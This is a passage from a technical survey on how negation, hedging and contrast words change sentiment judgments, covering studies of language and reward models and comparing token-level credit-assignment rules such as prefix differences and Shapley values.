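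| Phrase | Score of the word alone | Predicted by reversing | Predicted by shifting by 0.65 | Score people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.094 | −0.542 |
| never easy | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.052 | −0.112 |
| never better | 0.486 | −0.486 | −0.164 | 0.666 |

Reversal is almost exactly right for "never good", and shifting is close for "never easy". Both fail for "never better", because someone who has never been better is doing very well. No function of only the word's score and the negator could fit all three, unless tiny differences between the words' scores changed its output greatly.

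Some words not usually classed as negators also act like them. "Less" lowered positive words by 0.84, about as much as a typical negator. Zhu and colleagues found the same effect in the treebank for "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial". A scoring system that treated only "not" and "never" as special cases would miss these words.

### Why "not terrible" does not mean "good"

Negating a word denies that it applies, but what remains possible depends on the word. Zhu and colleagues point out that "not alive" means "dead", whereas "not tall" doesn't always mean "short". Someone who isn't tall may be of average height. Words of praise and blame mostly work like "tall". As Socher and colleagues explain, someone who calls a film "not terrible" says only that it is less bad than a terrible one.

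In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, "severe" has a score of −0.83. Reversal would put "not severe" at 0.83, but the average change of 0.79 takes it only to about −0.04, which is neutral. Negation also affects positive words more than negative ones, so "not good" is a criticism but "not bad" is only faint praise. "Not" lowered positive words by 0.96 and raised negative words by 0.74, so a word at 0.56 would typically fall to −0.40, while a word at −0.56 would rise only to 0.18.

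The distinction between negation and reversal also matters for factual answers. A trial might support the claim "this drug is not harmful" without supporting "this drug is beneficial". A reward model that treated negation as reversal would give both claims the same credit.

### Which words a negator applies to

The scope of a negator is the stretch of text it applies to, and finding it requires some grammatical analysis. In *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis*, Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso (2016) parse the sentence "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really ..." into a tree in which each word is attached to another. "Not" and "handsome" are both attached to "is", "very" is attached to "handsome", and the clause after "but" forms a separate branch.

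The sentiment program then works up the tree from the bottom. "Handsome" starts with a score of 4, and "very" raises it to 5. "Not" moves one level up the tree, to "is", and from there applies to the branch that contains "very handsome". It doesn't apply to the clause after "but", so "something that I really like" stays as positive as before.

The program applies negation to the right words but shifts their score too little. It uses the shifting rule with a constant of 4, which lowers "very handsome" from 5 to 1, so "not very handsome" still counts as a mild compliment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's raters scored positive words an average of 0.96 lower after "not very" on the study's own scale, enough to make nearly any of them negative.

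Programs without a parser usually guess the scope by counting words, for example by negating the next three. Vilares and colleagues use the sentence "I do not plan to make you suffer" to show why this fails. "Suffer" comes five words after "not", so a three-word window misses it. A five-word window would catch it, but would run past the "but" in the sentence about the man who isn't very handsome. The first sentence also negates only the plan, so someone could still suffer.

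Researchers have studied scope by marking it by hand in real text. In the 400 documents of the SFU Review Corpus, annotators marked each negator and the words it applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, give the example "I do not [call customer service often]", with the scope in brackets. The brackets mark how far the negation reaches, but the reader still has to infer that it mainly concerns "often", since the writer may well call customer service now and then. Scope can also come before the negator, as in a sentence from the corpus that says a ten-year age difference "is nothing".

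Yanaka and Yamamoto gave language models ten worked examples and asked them to find the scope of negation in new sentences. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was right 76% of the time when it copied out the words in the scope and 70% when it put brackets around them. Its accuracy fell to 33% when it had to name only the last word of the scope. It never succeeded when it had to mark every token as inside or outside the scope with a 1 or a 0. A simple heuristic got about 56% in each format.

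The last format looks most like per-token scoring, but the failure is probably weak evidence about how the model handles negation. The model could find most scopes when it was allowed to copy them, so the obstacle was likely writing out a long row of ones and zeros. A reward model doesn't have to do this because it computes its scores directly. But even the best result had about a quarter of scopes wrong, in short sentences with one negator each.

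### Negation inside words

Negation can also be part of a word, as in "unsafe", "impossible" or "careless". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 English expressions of negation: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, 36 other single words such as "not", "without" and "forbid", and 11 phrases such as "no longer". In Wikipedia, "not" accounts for 42% of the occurrences of those 36 single words, while "unable", the most common word with a negative prefix or suffix, accounts for 10% of the occurrences in its group.

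Words like "unsafe" are easy cases for a list of word scores because the list can give each one its own score, whereas it can't include every phrase that might follow "not". The difficulty for a language model depends on the tokenizer. If "unsafe" is one token, the model can learn its meaning as it would any other token's. If the tokenizer splits it into "un" and "safe", the meaning of "safe" depends on the token before it, just as the meaning of "good" does in "not good".

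Suffixes are worse because the negation can come after the token it negates. If a tokenizer splits "harmless" into "harm" and "less", a method that scores each token from the prompt and the text so far would score "harm" before "less" appeared. This error is similar to the one reversals cause, but it occurs within a single word.

Models seem to have room to improve here. Tan and Blanco further trained several language models to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation, then tested them on questions about negated passages. BERT-large, an older model, improved from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "unable", and to 48.3% after training on words such as "not". The gains are small, but they suggest that the model had learned less about negative prefixes and suffixes than about "not" from its ordinary training.

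Negation is common enough that a long response will nearly always include some. Tan and Blanco cite counts in which 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations and 13% in biomedical papers contain negation.

### Negation in current language models

Developers build reward models from language models, so a language model's trouble with negation may carry over to the reward model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, most with around seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers wrote 162 questions in four wordings each and paired every prompt with a negated version. For instance, one prompt might ask for an animal that can fly, and its partner for an animal that cannot.

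Without negation, the models ranked the right answer above the wrong one 92% to 97% of the time. With negation, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

Negation nevertheless moved the six models' preferences towards the newly correct answer in 95% to 98% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues call this share sensitivity, and it includes pairs where the shift is too small to change the model's answer. Suppose a model scores "bird" 5 points above "dog" when the prompt says "can fly", and 1 point above when it says "cannot fly". The model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

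To find out what held the models back, the researchers switched off part of their attention. From a chosen layer onwards, the last token of the prompt could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no content. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. Attention in the later layers had apparently been linking "fly" to "bird", as most text does, and overriding the better answer from earlier layers.

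Zhou and colleagues also looked for that better answer inside two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then produce a representation of the negated idea as a whole. For example, these layers promote the word "solid" after "not gas" and "America" after "not in Asia". In Llama, such words were among the most strongly promoted in more than 80% of cases. The researchers found that the model suppressed words related to the negated idea in only a little over 30% of cases. They tested only explicit negators and left words such as "unhappy" and "seldom" to later work.

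Larger commercial models have a similar weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks on facts, logic and images. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form. For example, a model fails if it still answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", since almost any other city would be correct.

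The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with Llama 3.1 8B doing worst at 71%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter version. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right kind, such as another city.

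The more confident a model was that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more likely it was to answer "Madrid" when asked for a city that isn't the capital. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle negation. The models weaken the original answer and strengthen a default answer of the same kind, such as "Paris". In failed cases, the same process occurred but was too weak to overcome the original answer. The models also repeated the original answer more often when it was already their default.

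This differs from the account by Zhou and colleagues, in which the model mainly builds a representation of "not gas". The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Something that isn't a gas is probably a solid or a liquid, so the model has something definite to represent, whereas "not the capital of Spain" could be any of thousands of cities.

Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to make larger corrections where its original answer was more confident. On five benchmarks not used in training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, with little loss of general ability. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised the share to 99%. But only 53% of the changed answers were then of the right kind, down from 97%, because the model had learned to avoid its old answer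 without learning what kind of answer was needed.

Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The questions are also odd, since people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the wording as a typing error.

More importantly, a reward model only has to score a finished statement, such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", without coming up with an alternative to Madrid. When two responses differ only in a "not", the direction of the change in score is enough to rank them correctly, so high sensitivity is encouraging for that case. But most responses differ in many ways at once, and then the size of the change matters too. If a "not" that makes a response dangerously wrong lowers its score by only a little, a more polished style could offset the drop.

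### Tests on reward models themselves

The most useful evidence would come from comparing reward models' scores for the same response with and without a negator. This is worth testing because Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to score favourable words higher than unfavourable ones, at least as one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Published tests have approached the problem in several ways.

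One approach changes the wording and keeps the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of responses from an established test of reward models and altered them in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The edits included paraphrasing, adding typing errors and appending empty phrases such as "and false is not true". One edit put the comment "bad" after each line of a correct program and "good" after each line of a faulty one. The ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy under all the main types of edit, and many of the more hostile edits brought accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the format in which two mathematical answers appeared could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

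So surface changes to a text can change a reward model's score even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers note that whether the score changes when the meaning does is a separate question. A model could fail their test because it reacts to every change, including negation.

*RM-Bench* (2024) comes closer to that second question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so a better model's style could not give away the answer. The rejected response contains a subtle error, and a missing "not" would be a good example. But the benchmark groups its 1,327 questions into chat, mathematics, code and safety, so an overall score doesn't show how a model handles negation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still used the benchmark to compare reward models in November 2026.

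In a small demonstration, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks the score of a reward model based on Qwen3-32B, specially trained to make its scores for unfinished responses consistent with its final ones. In response to a question about the capital of Italy, the score was highest at "Rome". It fell when the response continued to "Rome, GA", a town in the US state of Georgia, and also when the response wrongly called Rome "The City of Love". With the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", the score dipped and then partly recovered.

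A few later words can therefore cancel the credit for a correct one, at least in this model and for this question. If training rewarded each token by the change in score at that token, as RED does, "Rome" would still be rewarded and "GA" would be penalized. That seems fair here, because the answer was correct until "GA" was added.

The most direct test of negation is *NegT2IBench* (2026), which examines programs that generate pictures from descriptions and the automatic scores researchers use to judge those pictures. Some of the scores come from reward models trained on human preferences. The benchmark measures how well each score's ranking of the pictures agrees with people's, on a scale where 100 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 means the opposite order. Agreement for the six scores ranged from 20 to 49 when a description required one thing to be present. It fell to between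 −22 and 21 when a description required one thing to be absent, so at least one score tended to rank pictures higher when people thought they were worse.

The benchmark also tested language models that can process images, by asking them a positive and a negated version of a question about each picture. A model that understands both versions should change its answer every time. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 78% of the items. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 41%, and mostly repeated its answer to the positive question. But larger models were not always less affected by negation. Among six such models used as judges, negated wording reduced agreement with people by 8 to 19 points, and one of the two largest models lost 17.

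These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, because the negation was in the request and the reward models were judging pictures. They do show that a reward model can agree reasonably well with people on positive statements and lose nearly all of that agreement when a single "no" is added. The benchmark's own scoring method avoids the problem by storing each requirement as an item labeled present or absent, so no model has to interpret a negated sentence. A reward model for text can't avoid the problem this way, because the "not" is part of the response it has to judge.

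## Hedges and contrast: weakening and overturning a judgment

Putting "not" in front of "good" turns praise into criticism. Hedges such as "may" and "probably" usually only weaken the praise. In a reversal such as "good, but far too long", the praise stands, but a later complaint outweighs it.

### Three jobs of a hedge

Hedging words have at least three uses. One is to lower the speaker's commitment to a claim, as "probably" does in "The film is probably good". The linguist Ernst describes "probably" in roughly this way, as indicating how committed the speaker is to the truth of the rest of the sentence.

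In "The film could have been good", "could have been" expresses an unrealized possibility, not doubt, and most readers will infer that the film was a disappointment.

The "might" in "You might want to check that date" is there for politeness, and the speaker may know that the date is wrong. A system that gave "might" one fixed score would treat it the same in this correction as in "It might rain tomorrow," where it expresses uncertainty.

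### What modal verbs and adverbs do to a rating

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that, on a scale from −1 to 1, modal verbs lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.32 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.24. Modals therefore move a judgment towards neutral, whether it is positive or negative. Of 258 phrases that combined a modal with a positive word, 231 scored noticeably lower than the word alone and 9 noticeably higher.

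The table gives the average change for several modals and negators. The last column applies that change to a word as positive as "good", which scored 0.56.

| Modifier | Average change to positive words | Result for a word at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| can | −0.21 | 0.35 |
| must | −0.34 | 0.22 |
| might | −0.39 | 0.17 |
| could | −0.39 | 0.17 |
| would have been | −0.49 | 0.07 |
| may not | −0.76 | −0.20 |
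| not | −0.96 | −0.40 |
| cannot | −1.03 | −0.47 |
| will not be | −1.07 | −0.51 |

The last column shows calculated averages, not ratings that anyone gave. Each average comes from a different set of words, ranging from 6 words for "may not" to 45 for "not", so the column is only a rough guide.

A hedge can weaken the effect of a negator. "May" alone lowers positive words by 0.38 and "not" alone lowers them by 0.96, but "may not" lowers them by only 0.76, rather than by the sum of 1.34. This is because the hedge in "may not be good" applies to the criticism "not good" and softens it.

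"Can" is the mildest modal in the table, yet "cannot" is slightly stronger than "not". "Cannot" denies that something is possible, whereas "may not" only raises the possibility that something is false. A scoring system therefore has to determine whether the negation applies to the modal or the modal applies to the negation.

Degree adverbs, such as "very" and "fairly", had smaller and less predictable effects. On average, they shifted the scores of positive words by 0.20 and negative words by 0.17, in either direction. "Certainly" raised the score of "important" by about 0.21 but lowered the score of "hope" by about 0.31, perhaps because people often say "certainly hope" when they are worried. Hedging adverbs were more consistent, and "probably", "fairly" and "relatively" all lowered the scores of positive words.

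The raters saw each phrase on its own, so they couldn't tell whether "would be good" came from a forecast, a regret or a polite suggestion. Their average ratings therefore combine all three uses.

### When the situation is not real

"If the film were funny, I would recommend it" contains two favourable expressions but does not praise the film. Linguists call language about hypothetical or other non-actual situations "irrealis", and some sentiment systems have a special rule for it. In *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a positive or negative phrase becomes neutral when it combines with "could", "should", "would", "ought", "supposed" or "if". Vilares and colleagues apply a similar rule only to "if", and leave the phrase it introduces out of the sentence's sentiment total.

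The ratings only partly support the rule. "Would have been" brings the rating of a typical positive word close to zero, but "could" leaves it mildly positive. "Might" is not on Jiang and colleagues' list, but it changed ratings almost exactly as much as "could", which is on the list.

Even where the rule cancels the right words, a neutral score can be wrong. "Could have been good" implies criticism, which is lost if the phrase is scored as neutral. The rule would also cancel the warning in "This dose would be fatal to a child".

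### Which words a hedge applies to

Like a negator, a hedge has a scope. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to build programs that find hedges and their scopes in biology papers. To prepare the data, annotators marked the smallest phrase that expressed the doubt, and then the longest stretch of text that the doubt covered.

One example is a medical note in which mild thickening of the bladder wall "raises the question of cystitis". The whole phrase "raises the question of" is the hedge, since neither "raises" nor "question" expresses doubt by itself. Its scope covers "cystitis" but not the thickening. The annotators chose the longest scope they could so that deleting the marked text would leave a fact about the patient.

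Grammar largely determines where a hedge's scope begins and ends. If the hedge is a verb or a modal, its scope usually runs from the hedge to the end of the clause. A sentence adverb, as "probably" often is, covers the whole sentence. So does an adjective that follows the verb, as in "Cystitis is likely", where the hedge comes after the word it weakens.

Finding hedges was much easier than finding their scopes. The organizers used the F-score, which combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The best program scored 86.4 out of 100 at identifying sentences that contained a hedge, but the best score for marking the hedge and both ends of its scope was 57.3. The scoring was strict, and a program failed on a sentence if it included even one extra citation in the scope. These programs are also long out of date, but scope would probably still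 be the harder task.

In the competition, programs also had to find Wikipedia sentences with vague or unsupported wording, such as "some people claim". The best program scored only 60.2. The annotators' list included "clearly" and "obviously", which sound like the opposite of a hedge but can hide the same lack of evidence.

### Why the clause after "but" usually wins

"The film is slow but moving" is a recommendation, but it stops being one if the two adjectives are swapped. Socher and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in linguistics, explain that in "X but Y" the speaker concedes X and argues for Y. "But" often also signals a denied expectation, a use that Toosarvandani (2014), in *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, calls "counterexpectational". People expect a slow film to be dull, and the speaker adds "but moving" to say that this one isn't.

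Socher and colleagues tested four models on 131 sentences of this form from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, all with a different sentiment on each side of "but". In one, the reviewer says a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but "just enough spice". The tensor network got 41% of the sentences right, two simpler recursive networks got 37% and 36%, and the word-pair version of Naive Bayes got 27%.

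To pass, a model had to correctly label X, Y, and the phrase that joins "but" to Y. If it got each label right 74% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass on only 41% of sentences. So the low scores don't mean the models usually misjudged the reviews.

Researchers first tried to help models by giving them the rule for "but" directly. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) trained a network to give an "A but B" sentence the same sentiment as B, and reported better accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018) identified an important gap in the method behind that result.

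Later models learned much of the pattern from data. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) examined a sentiment model on 410 sentences in which "but" joined contrasting parts. The model labelled 84.63% correctly from the whole sentence and 84.39% from only the part after "but", a difference of one sentence. In the contrasts the paper describes, the second part has the same sentiment as the whole. The result therefore shows that the model can ignore the first part, but it does not measure how often people do so.

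A model can also wrongly treat "but" as positive or negative in itself. *LS-Tree* (2019) measured how several models combined words, and found that all of them gave words such as "but" and "not" a sentiment of their own. If a reward model made the same mistake, it would raise or lower a response's score for containing a contrast, whichever way the contrast went.

Recent language models still make errors with contrast in longer arguments. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.2, could tell if an argument was for or against a proposal. The models often classified an argument by the clause before "but" or "however" and gave too little weight to the conclusion after it. Across the study, models put an argument on the opposite side 433 times.

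*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments on public issues, reports a similar finding. Some of its texts on legalizing cannabis begin by admitting health risks or high taxes, then argue that legalization would undercut the black market and reduce imprisonment. Models often classified these texts as opposed to legalization. Of the 34 texts that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point to the other side before rebutting it.

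Both counts leave out the contrasts that models handled correctly, so neither is an error rate. If most texts in the benchmark began with a concession, 20 out of 34 would be no more than expected. The examples do show that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2013.

### Reversals without a "but"

A reversal can also build up over several sentences. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan trained programs to classify 1,400 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The best program recorded only which words appeared in each review and was right 82.9% of the time. When the researchers read the reviews to see what made the task difficult, they found a common pattern they called "thwarted expectations".

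One reviewer writes that a film "should be brilliant", praises the plot, the actors and Sylvester Stallone's efforts, and concludes that "it can't hold up". Another calls a film about the Spice Girls "really awful" and its plot terrible, then admits to loving it. In both reviews, most of the evaluative words express the opposite of the reviewer's overall judgment.

These reviewers signal the reversal with "However" and "But", though each signal affects far more than one clause. Other reviewers may give no signal, as in "The cast is superb. The trailer promised a thriller. I was asleep within twenty minutes." The last sentence contains no standard term of criticism and no marker of contrast, so the reader has to know what falling asleep implies about a thriller.

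Praise can also be for something other than the film. A reviewer of *An American Werewolf in Paris* criticizes the film by praising the actress Julie Delpy as "far too good for this movie".

Since reviewers often save their verdict for the end, the researchers also tagged each word as coming from the first quarter, middle half or last quarter of a review. Accuracy was 81.6%, slightly lower than without the tags, so simply giving late words more weight is evidently not enough.

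### Phrases that pull both ways

Within a short phrase, the last word has no special influence on the overall sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), in *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities*, collected 576 two- and three-word phrases from Twitter, each with at least one positive and one negative word, such as "happy accident" and "happy tears". People rated the phrases and the single words on the same scale.

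Copying the polarity of the last word gave the right answer for 57% of two-word phrases and 59% of three-word phrases. Always choosing the more common polarity would have done about as well. Copying the polarity of the word with the strongest rating was better, at 67% and 70%.

In a few cases, grammar helped predict whether a phrase was negative. When a positive adverb came before a negative adjective, as in "incredibly slow", the phrase was negative 89% of the time, because the adverb only strengthened the adjective. But when a positive adjective came before a negative noun, the phrase was negative just 53% of the time. For example, "great loss" is worse than "loss", but "happy tears" is positive.

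A trained program given each word's rating and part of speech reached 75% accuracy. When the researchers also gave it the words themselves, accuracy rose to between 81% and 82%. As with "never better", the meaning of a phrase depends on its particular words and not just on how positive they are.

### How composition systems settle a conflict

Jiang and colleagues wrote a small grammar for combining sentiment. They checked how often sentences need each kind of rule, using 100 sentences from the treebank and 100 from another collection of film reviews. A sentence can need several rules, so each column adds up to more than 100.

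| Rule | Example | Treebank sentences | Other review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the polarity when the other part is neutral or agrees | "a good film" is positive | 97 | 96 |
| Reverse it after a negator | "not good" is negative | 18 | 18 |
| Choose a winner when the parts conflict | "slow but moving" is positive | 18 | 20 |
| Cancel it in an unreal context | "would be good" is neutral | 6 | 9 |

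Conflicts between parts were therefore about as common as negation, appearing in nearly one sentence in five. These figures come from film reviews, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in chatbot responses.

When two parts of a phrase or sentence conflict, the grammar gives the whole the polarity of the part with the higher priority. "But", "however" and "yet" raise the priority of the part they introduce, while "although" and "despite" lower it. If neither part has a marker, no rule applies, so the grammar can't handle "happy accident" or the review of the sleep-inducing thriller. Jiang and colleagues avoided a general rule that would let either part determine the polarity, because a program learning from whole-sentence labels could use it to justify almost any answer.

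Lists of markers can also misclassify words. This one groups "nevertheless" with "although" as a word that lowers priority, but in "The film is slow. Nevertheless, I loved it", it raises the priority of "I loved it".

Vilares and colleagues use a milder rule, which cuts the score of the clause before "but" by a quarter and then adds the scores of the two clauses. In their sentence about the man who is "not very handsome", the first clause falls from 1 to 0.75, and the clause about what the speaker likes adds 1.15, for a total of 1.90. If the first clause had instead scored −2, which would suit its meaning better, the total would be −1.5 + 1.15 = −0.35, and the sentence would count as negative even though the speaker likes the man.

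Explicit rules now add little to a model already trained on a large amount of text. When Jiang and colleagues added their grammar to BERT, a language model from 2018, its accuracy on treebank sentences rose from 92.25% to 92.31%, or about one more correct sentence out of 1,821.

### Before or after

For a method that scores tokens one at a time, the most important properties of these constructions are how far the deciding word is from the words it affects and which comes first.

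| Construction | Example | Usual distance | Usual position of the deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "not very good" | A few words | Before |
| Hedge | "may be good" | Up to the end of the clause | Before, but sometimes after, as in "It's good, I think" |
| Reversal with a marker | "The plot is thin, but the film is a joy" | A clause or more | After |
| Reversal without a marker | "The cast is superb. … I was asleep within twenty minutes." | Several sentences | After |

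When a model scores "good" in "not very good" or "may be good", the negation or hedge has already appeared, so the model has the information it needs, though it could still get the strength or scope wrong. When it scores "thin" in the review of the joyful film, the "but" has not yet appeared, and no improvement in the model's understanding of language would let it predict that word with certainty.

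*The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023) predicted a sentence's final sentiment after each word. The prediction often changed at "but", before any of the next clause had appeared. For example, adding "but" after "Some days are really hard" raised the predicted level of determination. If a reward model's prefix scores behaved the same way, a method such as RED, which rewards each token for the change in score, would give "but" much of the credit for a reversal.

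Writers can sometimes put the marker first. "Although the plot is thin, the film is a joy" means the same as the version with "but", and a model already has "although" in its input when it scores "thin". But an early marker doesn't always prevent mistakes, because the openings that misled models in *PERSPECTRA* included clauses that began with "while" or "although".

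## One negated phrase under different scoring rules

Taking "not" into account when scoring "good" doesn't determine how much of the phrase's score each word should get. The phrase has only two words, so the shares can be calculated by hand, and common scoring rules differ even on whether a word's share is positive or negative.

### Why fixed word scores fail

Suppose each word has a fixed score s, the same in every text, and a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores.

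1. "Not good" scores lower than "good", so s(not) + s(good) < s(good), and s(not) must be negative.
2. "Not bad" scores higher than "bad", so s(not) + s(bad) > s(bad), and s(not) must be positive.
3. No number is both negative and positive, so no such scores exist.

More data or more careful labelling cannot solve this. Converting the total into a probability doesn't help either, because a higher total still gives a higher probability. Averaging the word scores avoids the contradiction, since a neutral "not" would move the scores for both "good" and "bad" closer to neutral. But an average could make "not good" negative and "not bad" positive only if "bad" scored higher than "good".

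Two studies support both assumptions about "not". Nearly every negated phrase in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings moved in the expected direction. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found the same pattern inside a network trained on Yelp reviews. A preceding "not" made the effect of 100 strongly positive words less positive and that of 100 strongly negative words less negative. "Extremely" strengthened both groups, and "the" had almost no effect.

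Although fixed word scores cannot handle negation, a model that only added them up classified 93.57% of the Yelp reviews correctly, only about two percentage points below the best network's 95.84%. The researchers then let 400 modifiers, such as "not", change the scores of the words after them, with an effect that faded over the next few words. This raised the simple model's accuracy to 95.40%.

### Five ways to score "not good"

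Suppose a scoring model gives 0 to an empty text, 0 to "not", +1 to "good" and −0.6 to "not good". These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in people's ratings, where "not good" is negative though less extreme than "good".

**Fixed word labels** give each word the score it has on its own, so "not" gets 0 and "good" gets +1. The total is +1, which has the wrong sign.

With **prefix differences**, the rule Li and colleagues use in RED, each word's reward is the change in score when it appears. "Not" leaves the score at 0, so its reward is 0. "Good" lowers the score from 0 to −0.6, so its reward is −0.6. The total is correct, but "good" receives the whole penalty.

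**Deletion** gives each word the score of the whole phrase minus the score of the phrase without that word. Without "not", the phrase would score +1, so "not" gets −0.6 − 1 = −1.6. Without "good", it would score 0, so "good" gets −0.6. These add up to −2.2, far below the phrase's actual score of −0.6.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in winnings on joining. Because the result depends on who joins first, a member's Shapley value is the average over all possible joining orders:

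φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here i is the member, S is the set of members who joined earlier, and v is the score of a set. When the members are words, each keeps its place in the text, and a blank replaces each word that hasn't joined yet. If "not" joins first, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −0.6. If "good" joins first, "good" gets +1 and "not" gets −1.6. The averages are −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "good", which add up to −0.6.

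**P2T**, from Wu and colleagues, uses the sizes of the deletion influences, 1.6 and 0.6. "Not" has 1.6 / 2.2, or about 73%, of the total influence, and "good" has about 27%. If "not good" is a whole reasoning step and the strength is 0.5, the rewards are

not: −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.73 × (−0.6) ≈ −0.82
good: −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.27 × (−0.6) ≈ −0.68.

The real method estimates the influences from gradients, so its numbers would differ somewhat. The version of P2T that keeps the sign of each influence would give the same rewards here, because both influences and the step's score are negative.

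| Rule | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word labels | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Prefix differences | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Deletion | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Shapley values | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| P2T | −0.82 | −0.68 | −1.5 |

Prefix differences and Shapley values both account for context, and under both methods the token rewards add up to the phrase's score. Prefix differences assign all of the negative reward to "good", while Shapley values assign it to "not" and give "good" a small positive reward. P2T's token rewards are not meant to add up to the phrase's score, because each token gets the full step score plus a bonus or penalty.

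The same thing happens with praise. If "bad" scores −1 and "not bad" scores +0.3, prefix differences give "bad" a reward of +0.3, whereas its Shapley value is −0.35.

### The part that belongs to the pair

The rules disagree because much of the phrase's score belongs to neither word. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the words' separate scores:

v(not good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(empty) = −0.6 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1.6.

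The phrase's score is therefore the sum of 0 from "not", +1 from "good" and −1.6 from their interaction. Fixed labels leave out the −1.6. Prefix differences assign all of it to the later word, and Shapley values assign half to each word. Deletion assigns the full −1.6 to each word, so its total is 1.6 too low.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose giving the pair its own share. For the example, their method returns 0, +1 and −1.6. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negator and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without such an interaction "needs fixing". In a network trained on film reviews, the interaction that captured the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the network's score.

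This works as an explanation, but reinforcement learning changes the probability of one token at a time, so someone has to decide which token in the pair gets the −1.6.

Scoring larger units is one way to avoid dividing a score between "not" and "good". *SCAR*, which uses Shapley values as rewards, often does this to save time, since an exact calculation for 20 tokens would involve over a million combinations. It uses a parser to group tokens into phrases in medium-length responses, and it scores whole sentences in long ones. But *SCAR* assigns each unit's reward to its last token, so if "not good" is one unit, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets the whole reward. If the phrase were the entire response, prefix differences would give the same rewards.

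### Negation inside trained networks

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) measured these interactions in a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The paper's method, contextual decomposition, splits the network's output into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words.

To isolate negation, they took the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracted the scores of the negator and of the words it negated, the same subtraction that gives −1.6 in the example. Negated praise scored clearly apart from negated criticism, such as "isn't a bad film", and both groups lay at the outer edges of the range of all interactions. When they used deletion instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

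They reported numbers for a related test on contrast, which used reviews where a passage making up between one-third and two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. One review praises the actress Robin Tunney, then complains that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". A method that can distinguish a passage's sentiment from the whole review's should score the positive passages higher than the negative ones. They measured this with a statistic that is 1 when the two sets of scores separate completely in that direction and 0 when they don't separate in that direction at all.

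| Method | Separation of positive and negative passages |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Deletion | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Integrated gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from a neutral text to the real one. It gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages because the sentiment of the whole review affected the scores of its parts. If a method like this were used to assign rewards, it would usually penalize praise in a negative review along with the criticism.

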